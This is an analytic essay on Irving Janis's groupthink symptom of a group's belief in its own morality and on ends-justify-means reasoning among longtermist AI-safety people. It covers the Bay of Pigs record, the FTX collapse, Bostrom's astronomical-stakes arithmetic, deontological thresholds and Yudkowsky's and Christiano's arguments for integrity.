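# Moral self-image and ends-justify-means reasoning in longtermist AI safety circles

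## What Janis meant by a group's belief in its own morality

Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to want agreement so badly that its members stop weighing the alternatives realistically. The Yale psychologist Irving Janis used the word in *Groupthink*, a November 1971 article in Psychology Today, to explain how very able people in the American government had blundered into the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, escalated the Vietnam War and, in 1941, left Pearl Harbor unprepared. He listed eight symptoms: an illusion of invulnerability, rationalising warnings away, belief in the group's inherent morality, stereotyped views of opponents, pressure on doubters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and self-appointed "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the other members.

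Some people work on the dangers of artificial intelligence because they think humanity's whole future depends on it. That aim gives them better grounds than most groups have for thinking well of themselves, so it is awkward to accuse them of believing in their own inherent morality. Critics have still asked whether this belief has led them to excuse dubious means or overlook their own failures. The criticism grew stronger after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the field lost a major donor.

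### The symptom and its two examples

Janis defined the symptom as an unquestioned belief among members in the inherent morality of their in-group, which inclines them to ignore the ethical consequences of their decisions. A group that has a very high opinion of itself but still examines what it does to other people does not have the symptom.

Janis describes the mechanism earlier in the article, where he remarks that groups that are soft on their own members are often hard on outsiders. Members are reluctant to raise an ethical issue if doing so implies that "this fine group of ours", with its humanitarianism and its high principles, could do something inhumane. Janis thought that members of a cohesive group take in its norms and stop criticising without deciding to. He distinguished this from keeping quiet for fear of punishment.

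In a passage reprinted in Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, Janis also argued that when a policy is harsh enough to trouble members' consciences, each member relies more on the group to maintain "his self-image as a decent human being", and so has a stronger motive to keep the group united. If Janis was right, members should voice moral doubts least when the group's means are worst, and lively debate over minor matters would be poor evidence that a group is healthy.

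Janis's main example is Arthur Schlesinger, a historian and special assistant to President Kennedy. In Janis's account, Schlesinger doubted the morality of the Bay of Pigs plan and objected strongly in a memorandum to Kennedy and Secretary of State Dean Rusk, but then suppressed his objections at the White House meetings. Schlesinger later wrote that he bitterly reproached himself for his silence. Janis also cites Senator William Fulbright, an outsider whom Kennedy invited to speak against the plan. When Fulbright finished, Kennedy moved on to another item without asking for reactions.

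The documents make this example less clear-cut than the article does. Schlesinger's memoranda of April 1961, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, are mostly about prudence. On 5 April he told Kennedy that he would favour getting rid of Fidel Castro if a "swift, surgical stroke" could do it. He worried that a drawn-out fight would create pressure to send in the Marines, that the Soviet Union would exploit it, and that it would damage the new administration's image. On balance he thought the risks of going ahead "slightly" greater than the risks of calling it off. On 10 April he advised that subordinates should tell whatever lies the operation needed, so that the President would not be implicated in them. He had reasoned similarly in an earlier memo, the *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy*, which the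 A-Mark Foundation's chronology dates to 11 February. There he wondered whether a covert operation in Haiti might lure Castro into attacking first, so that "the moral issue would be clouded".

The April papers contain some moral language. Schlesinger pointed out that the invasion would break the United States' obligations under the hemispheric and United Nations charters, and that a government which defended itself by appealing to a higher law would put itself on the same moral plane as the Soviet Union. But he presented even this as part of the difficulty of answering questions afterwards.

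If Schlesinger, the most persistent doubter on the staff, wrote almost entirely about reputation and risk, then the ethical question went largely unasked on paper as well as in the room, which supports Janis. But it also means that Schlesinger's objection was mainly practical, so he can't have been suppressing a moral one to preserve harmony. His silence is good evidence of self-censorship but rather indirect evidence of belief in inherent morality. Janis also uses him to illustrate pressure on doubters, the illusion of unanimity and mindguarding, so a good part of the list rests on one adviser's behaviour over a few weeks.

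The evidence for the Fulbright episode is somewhat stronger. On 9 May, after the invasion had failed, General Gray prepared summary notes on the 4 April meeting. They record Fulbright speaking out against the plan, but no reply to him. They also show Rusk openly opposing the plan at that meeting, though two days later he called it as good as anyone could devise. Because the notes are short, a reply to Fulbright could have been left out.

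For Vietnam, Janis relied on a book by the journalists David Kraslow and Stuart Loory about President Johnson's Tuesday lunches in 1966, at which a small circle of advisers chose bombing targets. The advisers scored each target on the military advantage of hitting it, the risk of losing American planes and airmen, the risk of drawing other countries into the war, and the risk of killing large numbers of civilians. Then they averaged the scores. Janis suspected, though he admitted he had little evidence, that this ritual made the advisers feel morally justified because civilian deaths were one of the factors they scored.

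Later work on individuals makes the suspicion more plausible but does not confirm it. *Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) describes a kind of self-deception in which people lose sight of the ethical side of a decision, aided by euphemism and small successive steps. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) applies the idea to negotiators who behave unethically without meaning to. The closest parallel to the lunches is an experiment described in Ethical Systems' *Decision Making*, in which researchers introduced a compliance system intended to reduce bad behaviour. People became less likely to see their choice as an ethical one, and they behaved badly more often. A compliance rule in an experiment is very different from a war cabinet, but the result fits Janis's guess that a procedure for handling the ethical question can become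 a reason to stop thinking about it.

### Why the evidence is mostly silence

Janis warned that evidence of this symptom usually lies in what members leave unsaid. By definition, members with this belief take their group's goodness for granted, so they have no occasion to mention it and historians will find few statements of it. Explicit arguments for the group's goodness may instead come from people who doubt it.

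A group's silence about ethics can have many causes. The members may have settled the question the week before, or seen correctly that the decision raised no ethical problem. They may have been afraid of the boss, or the note-taker may have been too lazy to record the discussion. An investigator who reads every silence as moral complacency will find the symptom in groups that don't have it. Silence becomes meaningful evidence when the decision plainly called for an ethical question, the record is full enough that the question would probably appear in it, and someone present is known to have raised it elsewhere. The Bay of Pigs easily meets the first condition but only partly meets the other two.

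### Ignoring the question and answering it

Ends-justify-means reasoning is the explicit argument that a normally wrong act is permissible because of the good it will bring about. Anyone who makes this argument has noticed that the act is normally wrong and is answering the question of whether it is justified, while group members with the symptom never ask that question. People often confuse the two because both end with well-meaning people doing harm.

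A group can take its own morality for granted without reasoning that the ends justify the means, and it can reason that way while doubting its own morality. A charity board, for example, might never check where a donor's money comes from, because he is a friend and the members think he obviously means well. None of them has argued that fraud is acceptable in a good cause, and they might all reject that argument if they heard it. A circle of activists, on the other hand, might distrust their own motives, debate for a month whether to deceive a regulator, and conclude that the stakes require it. The two groups need different remedies. The board needs someone whose job is to ask about the money. The activists have already questioned what they are doing, so they need either a better argument or a rule they will not argue themselves out of.

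Real cases do not always fit one category. Schlesinger's advice about who should do the lying is close to ends-justify-means reasoning, because he knew the statements would be lies and planned for them anyway. The bombing checklist is an intermediate case. By listing civilian deaths as one of four factors, the advisers had in effect answered the ethical question once and did not have to face it again when they met the following Tuesday. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, describes another intermediate state, moral disengagement, in which people suspend their usual standards when those standards become uncomfortable but still regard themselves as ethical. Its example is shoppers who want a piece of clothing that they know children made, and who then come to see child labour as less of a problem.

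The strongest evidence of a group's belief in its inherent morality would be minutes or messages showing that an ethically loaded decision went through without comment, together with signs that members had doubts they voiced only in private. It would also count if the group dismissed warnings about one of its own that it would have pursued if they had been about a stranger. Evidence against the belief would include records of members raising ethical objections during a discussion and changing the decision, or of the group investigating its own leaders before outsiders forced it to. Published self-criticism is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can write eloquently about their movement's general faults without questioning the decision they are currently making.

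Establishing ends-justify-means reasoning requires evidence that someone made the argument, preferably in private and before the act, and some sign that it influenced the decision. A rationalisation made up afterwards is not enough. Proof of an ordinary motive such as greed or panic would count against it, as would private messages in which the person refuses to do something wrong but useful. Public disavowals are limited evidence, since anyone prepared to deceive for a good cause would be prepared to issue one. After FTX fell, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism, wrote that a clear-thinking member of the movement should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning; Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* reproduces the statement. It is decent evidence of what he professes, but not of whether anyone had asked hard questions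 about FTX beforehand, which is where Janis's symptom would appear.

### Who the circles are

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and careful reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and then acting on the findings. *Frequent questions & honest objections*, on the movement's website, describes it as both a research field and a practical movement. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it is the overriding one. Longtermists pay special attention to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential, and many rank advanced AI at or near the top. "Longtermist AI safety circles" here means the people, organisations and funders who work on AI risk mainly for longtermist reasons.

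These groups overlap but are not the same. Many effective altruists spend their time and money on other causes, and Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* names global health and development among the community's main activities. In 2024 the software company AE Studio surveyed effective altruists and AI alignment researchers separately. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports about 375 respondents in all, and Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that about 125 of them were alignment researchers. The effective altruists were less enthusiastic about longtermist causes than about global health and animal welfare, though they had predicted that their community would favour longtermist causes. One critic objected that highly engaged members do favour longtermist causes and that less engaged members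 pull the average down. Berg replied that almost everyone in the sample was highly engaged, since it was limited to people who gave more than five hours a week to a cause. Either way, a charge that fits longtermists may not apply to effective altruists in general.

Someone who expects AI to endanger people alive today can work on AI safety without being a longtermist. AE Studio did not ask the effective altruists it surveyed whether their interest in AI came from concern for people alive today or for distant generations, so the survey cannot show how many had each concern.

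FTX linked these circles to a scandal. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, planned as a student to work on animal welfare until MacAskill persuaded him that he could do more good by "earning to give", or taking a high-paying career and donating the proceeds. He became one of the movement's largest donors, and in 2022 his foundation set up the FTX Future Fund to make grants for longtermist causes, including AI safety. FTX collapsed that November amid allegations that it had misused customers' money, and a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The evidence behind the conviction also bears on his motives.

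Janis studied small groups that met in a room, had a leader and made decisions. His ideas therefore apply better to the boards and grantmaking teams within effective altruism than to the whole movement, which *Find the best ways to help others* calls "a global network". For example, Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, had trustees who could have asked about a donor, and their conduct is the kind of group behaviour Janis studied. Surveys and blog posts show what the wider movement believes, but they are poor evidence of what a particular board left unsaid.

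In *Groupthink*, Aldag (2022) quotes Janis's 1989 rule that a diagnosis of groupthink requires practically all the symptoms, along with the conditions that produce them and the defective decision-making that follows. Aldag, a management scholar who thinks later tests have given the model little support, adds that Janis meant the theory for decisions under severe stress. People who believe they have a few years to prevent human extinction may well be under that kind of stress, but a routine grant round probably doesn't involve it. Finding that a longtermist organisation took its own goodness for granted would therefore establish only one symptom, which is not enough to diagnose groupthink.

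## Whether astronomical stakes can justify harmful means

Anyone who argues that an end justifies a harmful means needs an end that matters more than the harm. Longtermists have the largest one available, the whole human future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated its size in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

Bostrom supposed that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and could support a billion people at a time. That comes to 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives if each lasts a century. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. So Bostrom valued a small reduction in the risk of extinction by multiplying the lives at stake by the change in probability. By this calculation, reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth as much, in expectation, as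 saving 100 million people (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸).

Nick Bostrom estimated that at least 10⁵² lives are possible if future minds mostly run on computers spread across the reachable universe. He wrote that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs give 10³⁰, so he understated the result by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't affect his argument, because either number far outweighs anything a government or charity could do for people now alive.

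The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, that a life counts equally whenever it is lived, and that a life which never begins is a loss. Bostrom offered the conclusion to people acting from "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". Under his rule, "maxipok", they should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, but he called it a rule of thumb because there are other moral ends. He wanted to direct altruistic effort to where it would do most good. But the multiplication gives the same result whether a donor reduces the risk by funding research or by hurting somebody.

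### The hidden person in Germany

Olle Häggström, a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics, showed where this could lead in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016). The dragons of the title are existential risks, as Bergström (2016) explains in a Swedish review, and Häggström thinks some scientific advances could be very dangerous.

Häggström was uneasy about politicians taking Bostrom's reasoning literally as a guide to policy. In his example, the head of the CIA tells the American president that somebody in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and intends to wipe out humanity with it. The plan has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and nobody knows who the person is or where in Germany to look. A president who accepts Bostrom's argument multiplies the 10¹⁶ lives at stake by 10⁻⁶ and gets ten billion lives in expectation. Germany has about 80 million inhabitants, so a nuclear attack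 that killed all of them would seem to save 125 lives for each one it took.

One reply is that destroying Germany might set off a wider nuclear war, and if the attack raised the chance of extinction by more than one in a million, the same arithmetic would condemn it. Bostrom's paper supports this reply. He thought that the indirect effect of saving a billion lives on total existential risk, in whichever direction, almost certainly matters more than the direct benefit. By the same reasoning, the indirect effects of killing 80 million people would presumably matter more than the deaths. The reply is probably right about any real president, but it isn't very comforting, because it makes the deaths themselves almost irrelevant. The president spares the Germans because of what bombing them might do to everyone else. Häggström could also restore his objection by stipulating that the attack has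 no side effects.

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad argues instead that estimates of the number of future lives, such as Bostrom's, are inflated. He begins with cumulative risk. To reach 10¹⁶ lives, humanity has to survive ten million centuries, so the estimate depends heavily on the risk in later centuries. Suppose the risk of extinction stays at 1% per century, far below the 10–20% that Bostrom calls a fairly typical estimate for this one. Humanity can then expect to last about another hundred centuries. At a billion lives per century, that is 10¹¹ lives, and a one-in-a-million reduction in risk saves 100,000 of them. The president would be killing 800 people for every one he saved. For him to save as many people as he killed, the risk would have to fall to about one in 80,000 per century and stay there.

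Many longtermists expect the risk to fall steeply once humanity gets through a dangerous period, and if they are right, the astronomical figures apply again. So Häggström's conclusion depends on a forecast about the distant future that nobody can check. That should alarm a careful president, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false.

The president might also refuse to stake so much on so small a probability. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill call this one of the most plausible ways their case might fail. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives saves a million in expectation, yet it seems at least permissible to save a thousand lives for certain instead. Greaves and MacAskill are still reluctant to give up expected value, partly because the alternatives have strange results. Any consistent theory that refuses such gambles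 must sometimes turn down an arbitrarily larger prize to avoid an arbitrarily small drop in the odds of winning.

They also point out that ordinary people act on small probabilities. A cyclist who rides 35 miles runs about a one-in-a-million risk of dying and sensibly wears a helmet. Häggström's story uses the same probability, so a longtermist who cites the helmet to show that such probabilities deserve attention can't then dismiss the president's calculation because its odds are tiny. Wearing a helmet is a minor inconvenience, whereas the attack would kill 80 million people. But the president has already weighed those deaths against the larger figure of ten billion.

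### Singer's and Torres's warnings

Peter Singer, whose utilitarian arguments inspired effective altruism, made a similar complaint in *The Hinge of History*, a column of October 2021. He warned that people who view today's problems in the light of existential risk may come to see those problems as trivial and almost any means of survival as justified. He noted that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history had given Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes. Singer did not suggest that any living longtermist would countenance atrocities, but Marx hadn't contemplated state terror in his name either.

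Singer worried about neglect as well as harm. Matt Ball's blog post *Against longtermism short again* (2021), prompted by Singer's piece, compares longtermists to someone in 1938 who knows what is happening in Nazi Germany and has influence over policy, but talks about asteroids. Ordinary morality distinguishes neglecting people from attacking them. But a participant in *Is existential risk a useless category*, an online discussion among effective altruists, observed that for a consequentialist the difference is not fundamental. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and the victims die in both cases. So a reader who accepts Bostrom's numbers as a reason to let present people go without help needs a further principle to rule out harming them for the same reason.

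The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, made this charge most forcefully. In a short 2021 book, Torres argued that longtermists would have to be willing to commit horrendous acts, such as destroying Germany. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, an essay from the same year, Torres added that the "potential" longtermists want to protect is itself a contestable vision, which involves subjugating nature, colonising space and having vast numbers of people live in computer simulations. If so, critics can question the end as well as the means, because many of the people the plan might hurt would not want its goal.

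Among longtermism's defenders, Haydn Belfield (2021) conceded in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* that many of the criticisms of Bostrom were fair, but argued that newer versions of longtermism escape them, above all the one in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. *Remarks about longtermism* similarly accuses Torres of confusing longtermism with technological utopianism, while admitting that some early longtermists overemphasised the utopian part. Avital Balwit, a researcher at the institute that Bostrom directed, complained in *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* that Torres quoted selectively. Torres answered her almost line by line and, in *A Harmful Idea*, also pointed out that Balwit was defending her boss, which is relevant but doesn't settle whether Torres quoted fairly.

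Belfield's treatment of mass surveillance shows a weakness in this kind of defence. A right is not very secure if it survives only because violating it would fail a cost-benefit test. Bostrom had explored surveillance as a way to stop individuals from using cheap and devastating weapons. Belfield objects that existential risks have come mainly from states and large companies, so watching everyone would bring only small benefits and would fail such a test. This is a good objection to the policy, but it does not challenge the principle behind it, and Belfield goes on to ask what longtermism would require if anybody with a microwave could make a nuclear weapon.

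None of these replies fully answers Singer's worry that later, less scrupulous readers might misuse the idea. But the same worry applies to any cause with a sufficiently grand aim. As Daily Nous remarks, nobody expects religious believers to abandon God because some crusaders thought he had sent them to kill. The comparison with Marx gives longtermists a reason to state limits on their argument, whether or not the argument is sound.

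### A limit inside the argument

Greaves and MacAskill do state one. They separate the question of which options have the best results from the question of what people ought to do. Someone might agree that protecting the far future would do the most good, and deny that anyone has a duty to do it, because moral rules or personal commitments get in the way. To connect the two, Greaves and MacAskill propose what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. It has two premises:

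1. If a decision could do an enormous amount of good or harm, no serious side-constraint stands in the way, and any personal prerogatives are fairly minor, then people ought to pick an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions that people face today meet all three of these conditions.

It follows that one ought to choose a near-best option in those decisions. Greaves and MacAskill have argued that the near-best options are those that are near-best for the far future. A side constraint is a moral rule, such as not lying or not killing, that limits what people may do, even to bring about a better outcome. A prerogative is a permission to favour one's own life and projects.

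The condition about side-constraints limits the argument to choices that don't violate them. Greaves and MacAskill are mainly thinking of people deciding where to donate or which career to choose. A donor who funds pandemic preparedness instead of malaria nets has not lied to anybody or stolen anything. Häggström's president is not in that position, so the argument doesn't apply to him. Hayden Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, reads the argument in the same restricted way. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls the principle extremely modest, because even a person who thinks some acts are wrong whatever the consequences could accept it.

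But the condition only limits the cases to which the argument applies. It doesn't forbid anything in the remaining cases, so a longtermist can't use the two premises to decide whether to commit fraud. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether the long-term good could justify atrocities, as the guillotine might seem justified if the French Revolution led to liberal democracy. They think not, for two reasons. An absolute or nearly absolute prohibition is much more plausible when the constraint is this serious. And in almost all cases, some other option would do a similar amount of long-term good without the atrocity; for example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

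Their second reason is true of most real decisions, and it is useful advice to anyone who thinks a crime is the only option. It fails when there are no harmless alternatives, as in the case Häggström constructed. Their argument then rests mostly on the first reason, and Greaves and MacAskill do not commit to absolute prohibitions. They also say that justifying a breach of such a constraint takes more than expected goodness, but they do not say what else it takes.

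The word "serious" also matters, because Greaves and MacAskill write that comparatively minor constraints and prerogatives give way when a huge amount is at stake. They cite the common objection to Kant's view that one must not lie even to save a friend's life. Most people would lie to save the friend. If a very good outcome for one person can excuse a lie, then an astronomically good one can presumably excuse quite a lot of misleading statements, broken promises and withheld information. The argument's safeguards are therefore stronger against mass murder than against minor dishonesty, which is more likely to tempt an organisation.

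Andreas Mogensen reports in *Staking Our Future* that Greaves and MacAskill at first appealed to a broader principle, that constraints and prerogatives tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high. By 2021 they had rewritten it to cover only cases without serious constraints. This is some evidence that philosophers inside the movement noticed the danger and changed their argument well before FTX collapsed.

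### Constraints that give way

Some philosophers hold that certain constraints are absolute, so that it is wrong to torture an innocent person even if everyone will otherwise die. Others hold that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, but permissible above some threshold, perhaps a thousand lives saved or a million. This threshold view is often called moderate deontology, where deontology is the family of views that some acts are wrong for reasons other than their results. Many people find it the natural position because they object both to killing for a small gain and to letting the world end to keep one's own conscience clear.

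Astronomical stakes are a particular problem for moral views with thresholds. Suppose a moderate deontologist allows killing only when it saves at least a thousand lives for each life taken. On Bostrom's cautious estimate, the attack on Germany saves 125 lives for each person killed, so the constraint holds. But Bostrom also gives 10³⁴ years of biological human life as a lower bound for what the reachable universe could support. That is about 10³² lives, so a one-in-a-million reduction in risk saves 10²⁶ lives in expectation, or more than 10¹⁸ for each person killed. This exceeds any threshold that anyone has seriously proposed. The moderate deontologist set the threshold with wars and disasters in mind, but ordinary policy decisions also exceed it if they have even a minute effect on the risk of extinction.

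The absolutist avoids this problem but has others. Almost everything people do, including driving to work, carries some risk of killing an innocent person, so an absolutist has to say, without weighing costs and benefits, how much risk breaks the rule. Very few people would stand by a rule against lying if the threat to humanity were certain and a single lie would avert it.

A moderate deontologist can instead deny that a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous number could reach a threshold. The threshold might require that disaster is likely, or that the people in danger already exist. Karri Heikkinen examines a related view, that there are limits on adding up small benefits to different people. In Häggström's case, each German loses a whole life for certain, while each possible future person's chance of living rises by one in a million. On a strict version of the view, no number of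 these small gains can outweigh one such loss. Heikkinen argues that views of this kind conflict with strong longtermism, and he traces the conflict to the principle about stakes in Greaves and MacAskill's argument.

Greaves and MacAskill respond that the view would rule out duties people do have. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a minute difference to any other particular person, yet many such people had a duty to fight. This is a fair point about duties to help, but Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that nobody in their examples has to pass up the chance to save many identified people. Killing identified people is even harder to justify than failing to save them, so the wartime example does little to support the president.

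In *Staking our future*, Mogensen argues against the view, which he says most people accept, that enough good will always outweigh respect for rights. He also describes a view on which people have no duty to protect the far future, even if doing so would be by far the best outcome. This view relies on the non-identity problem. Policies with long-run effects also change which people are born, so those who live under a bad policy can't complain that a better one would have benefited them. Greaves and MacAskill answer that this reasoning would also weaken the case for acting on climate change, since most of the expected damage falls on people who are not yet born.

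More recent work has moved further from the view that expected value settles everything. The collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, includes critics as well as supporters. One commentary on it, *Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism*, finds that the chapters by Curran, Unruh and Riedener lean towards side-constraints and a plurality of values. It recommends that longtermists keep firm constraints and a minimum level of duty to people living now. Unruh has argued that the duty to help others is inherently limited, rather than a general duty to make things go best from which people can be excused. If she is right, the size of the future creates no duty to maximise, so constraints aren't needed to limit such a duty.

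Giacomo Floris (2026) argues that respecting the rights of distant future people should be a key moral priority, even though those rights are weaker, other things being equal, than the rights of people alive today. This gives longtermists a reason to care about the far future that doesn't start from the number of future lives. It also makes sacrificing present people harder to justify, because their rights are stronger.

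Longtermism alone does not imply that the ends justify the means. A person can think the future matters enormously and still hold that fraud is wrong whatever it pays for. But some combinations of views do imply it. One fairly common combination is to judge actions by expected value, accept Bostrom's larger estimates of how many people could live in the future, and hold that moral constraints give way when enough is at stake. Anyone who holds all three views has to justify restraint by its consequences.

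### The consequentialist's case against fraud

Many consequentialists think they can find a reason not to use harmful means. Naive consequentialists judge each act by its directly estimated results. Sophisticated consequentialists recommend keeping rules and a good reputation, because they think people who do so bring about better results overall. In a standard example, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. A naive consequentialist would favour killing the patient, since five lives outnumber one. A sophisticated consequentialist would object that people would stop going to hospitals if surgeons did this.

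The same reasoning applies to a trader who could secretly take $1 billion of customers' money and donate it to AI safety. He may get caught, and courts would then try to recover the money, including whatever he had already given away. The cause would lose the trust of donors, officials and recruits, and it would miss out on the good he could have done by staying honest. He may also have overestimated what the donation would achieve or underestimated how much the losses would hurt customers.

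Suppose, to use invented figures, that an undetected theft gains the cause $1 billion, while a detected one gains it nothing and costs it $3 billion in future donations. This calculation ignores the harm to customers, as a person reasoning this way might. If the chance of detection is 30%, the expected result is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3, or a loss of $200 million. If it is 20%, the expected result is a gain of $200 million. The theft has a positive expected result whenever the estimated chance of detection is below 25%, and the person making that estimate is the one who wants the money.

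The Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means*, published soon after FTX collapsed, makes a version of this complaint. If fraud is wrong because people find out about it, then the wrong seems to lie in the discovery, and anyone who expects to keep the fraud secret can persuade themselves to commit it. The essay suggests that the consequentialist's defence might be philosophically sound but still dangerous to state publicly.

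The complaint is partly unfair, because some of the harms don't depend on discovery. Customers who can't withdraw their savings suffer whether or not they know why, and a miscalculation is just as wrong if nobody finds out about it. A sophisticated consequentialist can also say that the trader should become someone who doesn't consider fraud, because people who reopen the question whenever fraud looks profitable will sometimes get it wrong. But the essay is right about how the reasoning works under temptation. A person who understands that the rule exists for its results knows what an exception would look like, and is likely to think that the present case is one.

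Popular versions of the theory make this worse. Daily Nous observes that philosophers have developed many subtle forms of consequentialism, but people usually leave the seminar room with the simplest kind. It also quotes the philosopher Eric Schliesser, who complains that when utilitarian projects go wrong, insiders blame misguided practitioners and never ask whether something in utilitarian thought caused the trouble. He thinks utilitarians should count the risk of their theory among its consequences.

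### Distrusting one's own verdict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk and a strong influence on these circles, had tried to account for something like that risk in a 2008 blog post, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued that evolution favored people who sincerely believed they were seizing power for the tribe, then used it for themselves and their families. Modern people therefore run on what he called "corrupted hardware", and should expect to feel convinced far more often than is warranted that breaking the rules would serve everyone.

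He concluded that a person who wants good consequences and knows about this bias should follow the rule "do not cheat to seize power, even when it would help the tribe". The bias would produce the conviction that the present case is an exception, so that conviction is poor evidence. The words in brackets in his title leave open the possibility that a mind without the bias could reason differently. When critics put the trolley problem to him, in which killing one person will definitely save five, he accepted the killing in the hypothetical but denied that a real human could be so sure of the facts.

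In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to benefit the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence. Such people could have been sincere and careful and still been badly wrong, which fits Yudkowsky's argument well. But Greaves and MacAskill draw a milder lesson than he does. They think people should allow for unknown considerations when setting probabilities, and then go on using expected value.

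A simple calculation can test how much protection self-distrust gives, though its figures are only illustrative because nobody has measured the relevant rates. Suppose that people feel tempted to break a serious moral rule for the greater good on 100,000 occasions, and that in 1 case in 1,000 the violation would do more good than harm. Suppose also that they judge 95% of the beneficial cases and 95% of the harmful ones correctly. They would approve 95 of the 100 beneficial violations, but they would also wrongly approve 5% of the 99,900 harmful ones, which is 4,995. Of the 5,090 violations they approved, just under 2% would do more good than harm.

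Even people who are right 95% of the time would wrongly approve many more violations than they rightly approve, because on these assumptions cases where wrongdoing does more good than harm are so rare. If a typical mistake does about as much harm as a typical success does good, a rule against all such violations is far better than case-by-case judgement, since it prevents 4,995 harms and gives up only 95 benefits.

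Astronomical stakes weaken that conclusion. There are about 53 wrong approvals for every right one, so acting on a favourable verdict still has positive expected value when the claimed benefit is more than about 53 times the harm. The attack on Germany meets that condition, since it promised to save 125 lives for each one it took. With Bostrom's larger estimates of the future, the claimed benefit would outweigh the harm even after almost any fixed discount for human error. A longtermist could therefore accept everything Yudkowsky says about corrupted hardware and still carry out the terrible act.

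Two changes to the calculation make the discount effective again. The first is to assume that bigger claims are less reliable. A person who says a lie will save ten people is more believable than one who says it will save 10²⁶. If the chance of being right falls as fast as the claimed benefit rises, a bigger claim does not increase the expected benefit.

The other change concerns what a mistake costs. So far the harm of a wrong approval has stayed the same size however much was at stake. But someone who commits fraud for the sake of AI safety, and turns out to be wrong about its benefits, may discredit AI safety, and so damage the thing that made the stakes so high. Write *B* for the claimed benefit, *H* for the ordinary harm, and *k* for the fraction of *B* that a mistaken violation destroys. The violation then has positive expected value only if

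95 × *B* > 4,995 × (*H* + *k* × *B*).

If *k* is more than 95 ÷ 4,995, or about 1.9%, no value of *B* satisfies the inequality. Making the future more valuable increases both sides, but the right-hand side grows faster. For Häggström's president, 1.9% of a one-in-a-million chance is roughly one in 50 million. To go ahead, he would have to believe that a mistaken nuclear attack on Germany would raise the risk of extinction by less than that.

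This is probably the best consequentialist answer to the objection, because it doesn't depend on the future being small. It is less clear how widely it applies. The head of a major donor or laboratory could easily set the cause back by 2% through a scandal, but a junior employee who is slightly dishonest in a grant report probably couldn't, so *k* may be close to zero for them. As with the serious and minor constraints, the argument protects best against spectacular crimes.

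It also depends heavily on the error rate, as the next table shows. Every row assumes that people approve 95% of the violations that really are beneficial. The last column leaves out any damage to the cause.

| Share of tempting violations that are truly beneficial | Share of harmful ones that people wrongly approve | Chance that a favourable verdict is right | Benefit needed, as a multiple of the harm |
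|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1.9% | 53 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 0.5% | 210 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 16% | 5.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 90% | 0.1 |

Yudkowsky thinks that people err mostly in their own favour, which suggests something like the second row, and at that rate the attack on Germany no longer passes. The last row shows the calculation as it looks to people who are nearly certain of their own judgement and good intentions. Members of a group with Janis's symptom take the group's goodness for granted, so they would have no reason to assume a higher error rate. They could agree with every step of Yudkowsky's argument and conclude that their verdict was 90% reliable. If they actually erred 5% of the time, like the people in the first row, the verdict would be right in about one case in fifty.

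## What members were told and what they say they believe

Effective altruists could read warnings against this kind of overconfidence long before FTX collapsed. Yudkowsky wrote about corrupted hardware in 2008, and between 2016 and 2022 several prominent members told others not to lie or do harm for the sake of the cause. The reasons they gave matter as much as the instructions, because someone who thinks a fraud is justified will check whether the reason for the rule applies to him.

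### Acting as if everyone will know

The most exact rule comes from *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016) by Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people want). He posted the essay on his blog and the movement's online forum, and addressed it to people who want to "go all-in on consequentialism". Christiano picks the option whose consequences he likes best, but when he imagines choosing an action, he pretends that the choice causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who would choose it.

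Suppose a friend has told him a secret, and sharing it would do some good. She probably wouldn't have told him if she had known he would share it. So he works out how bad it would have been if she had kept it to herself, and counts that loss against sharing it. This is odd, since she has already told him, but he decides as though he didn't know that yet.

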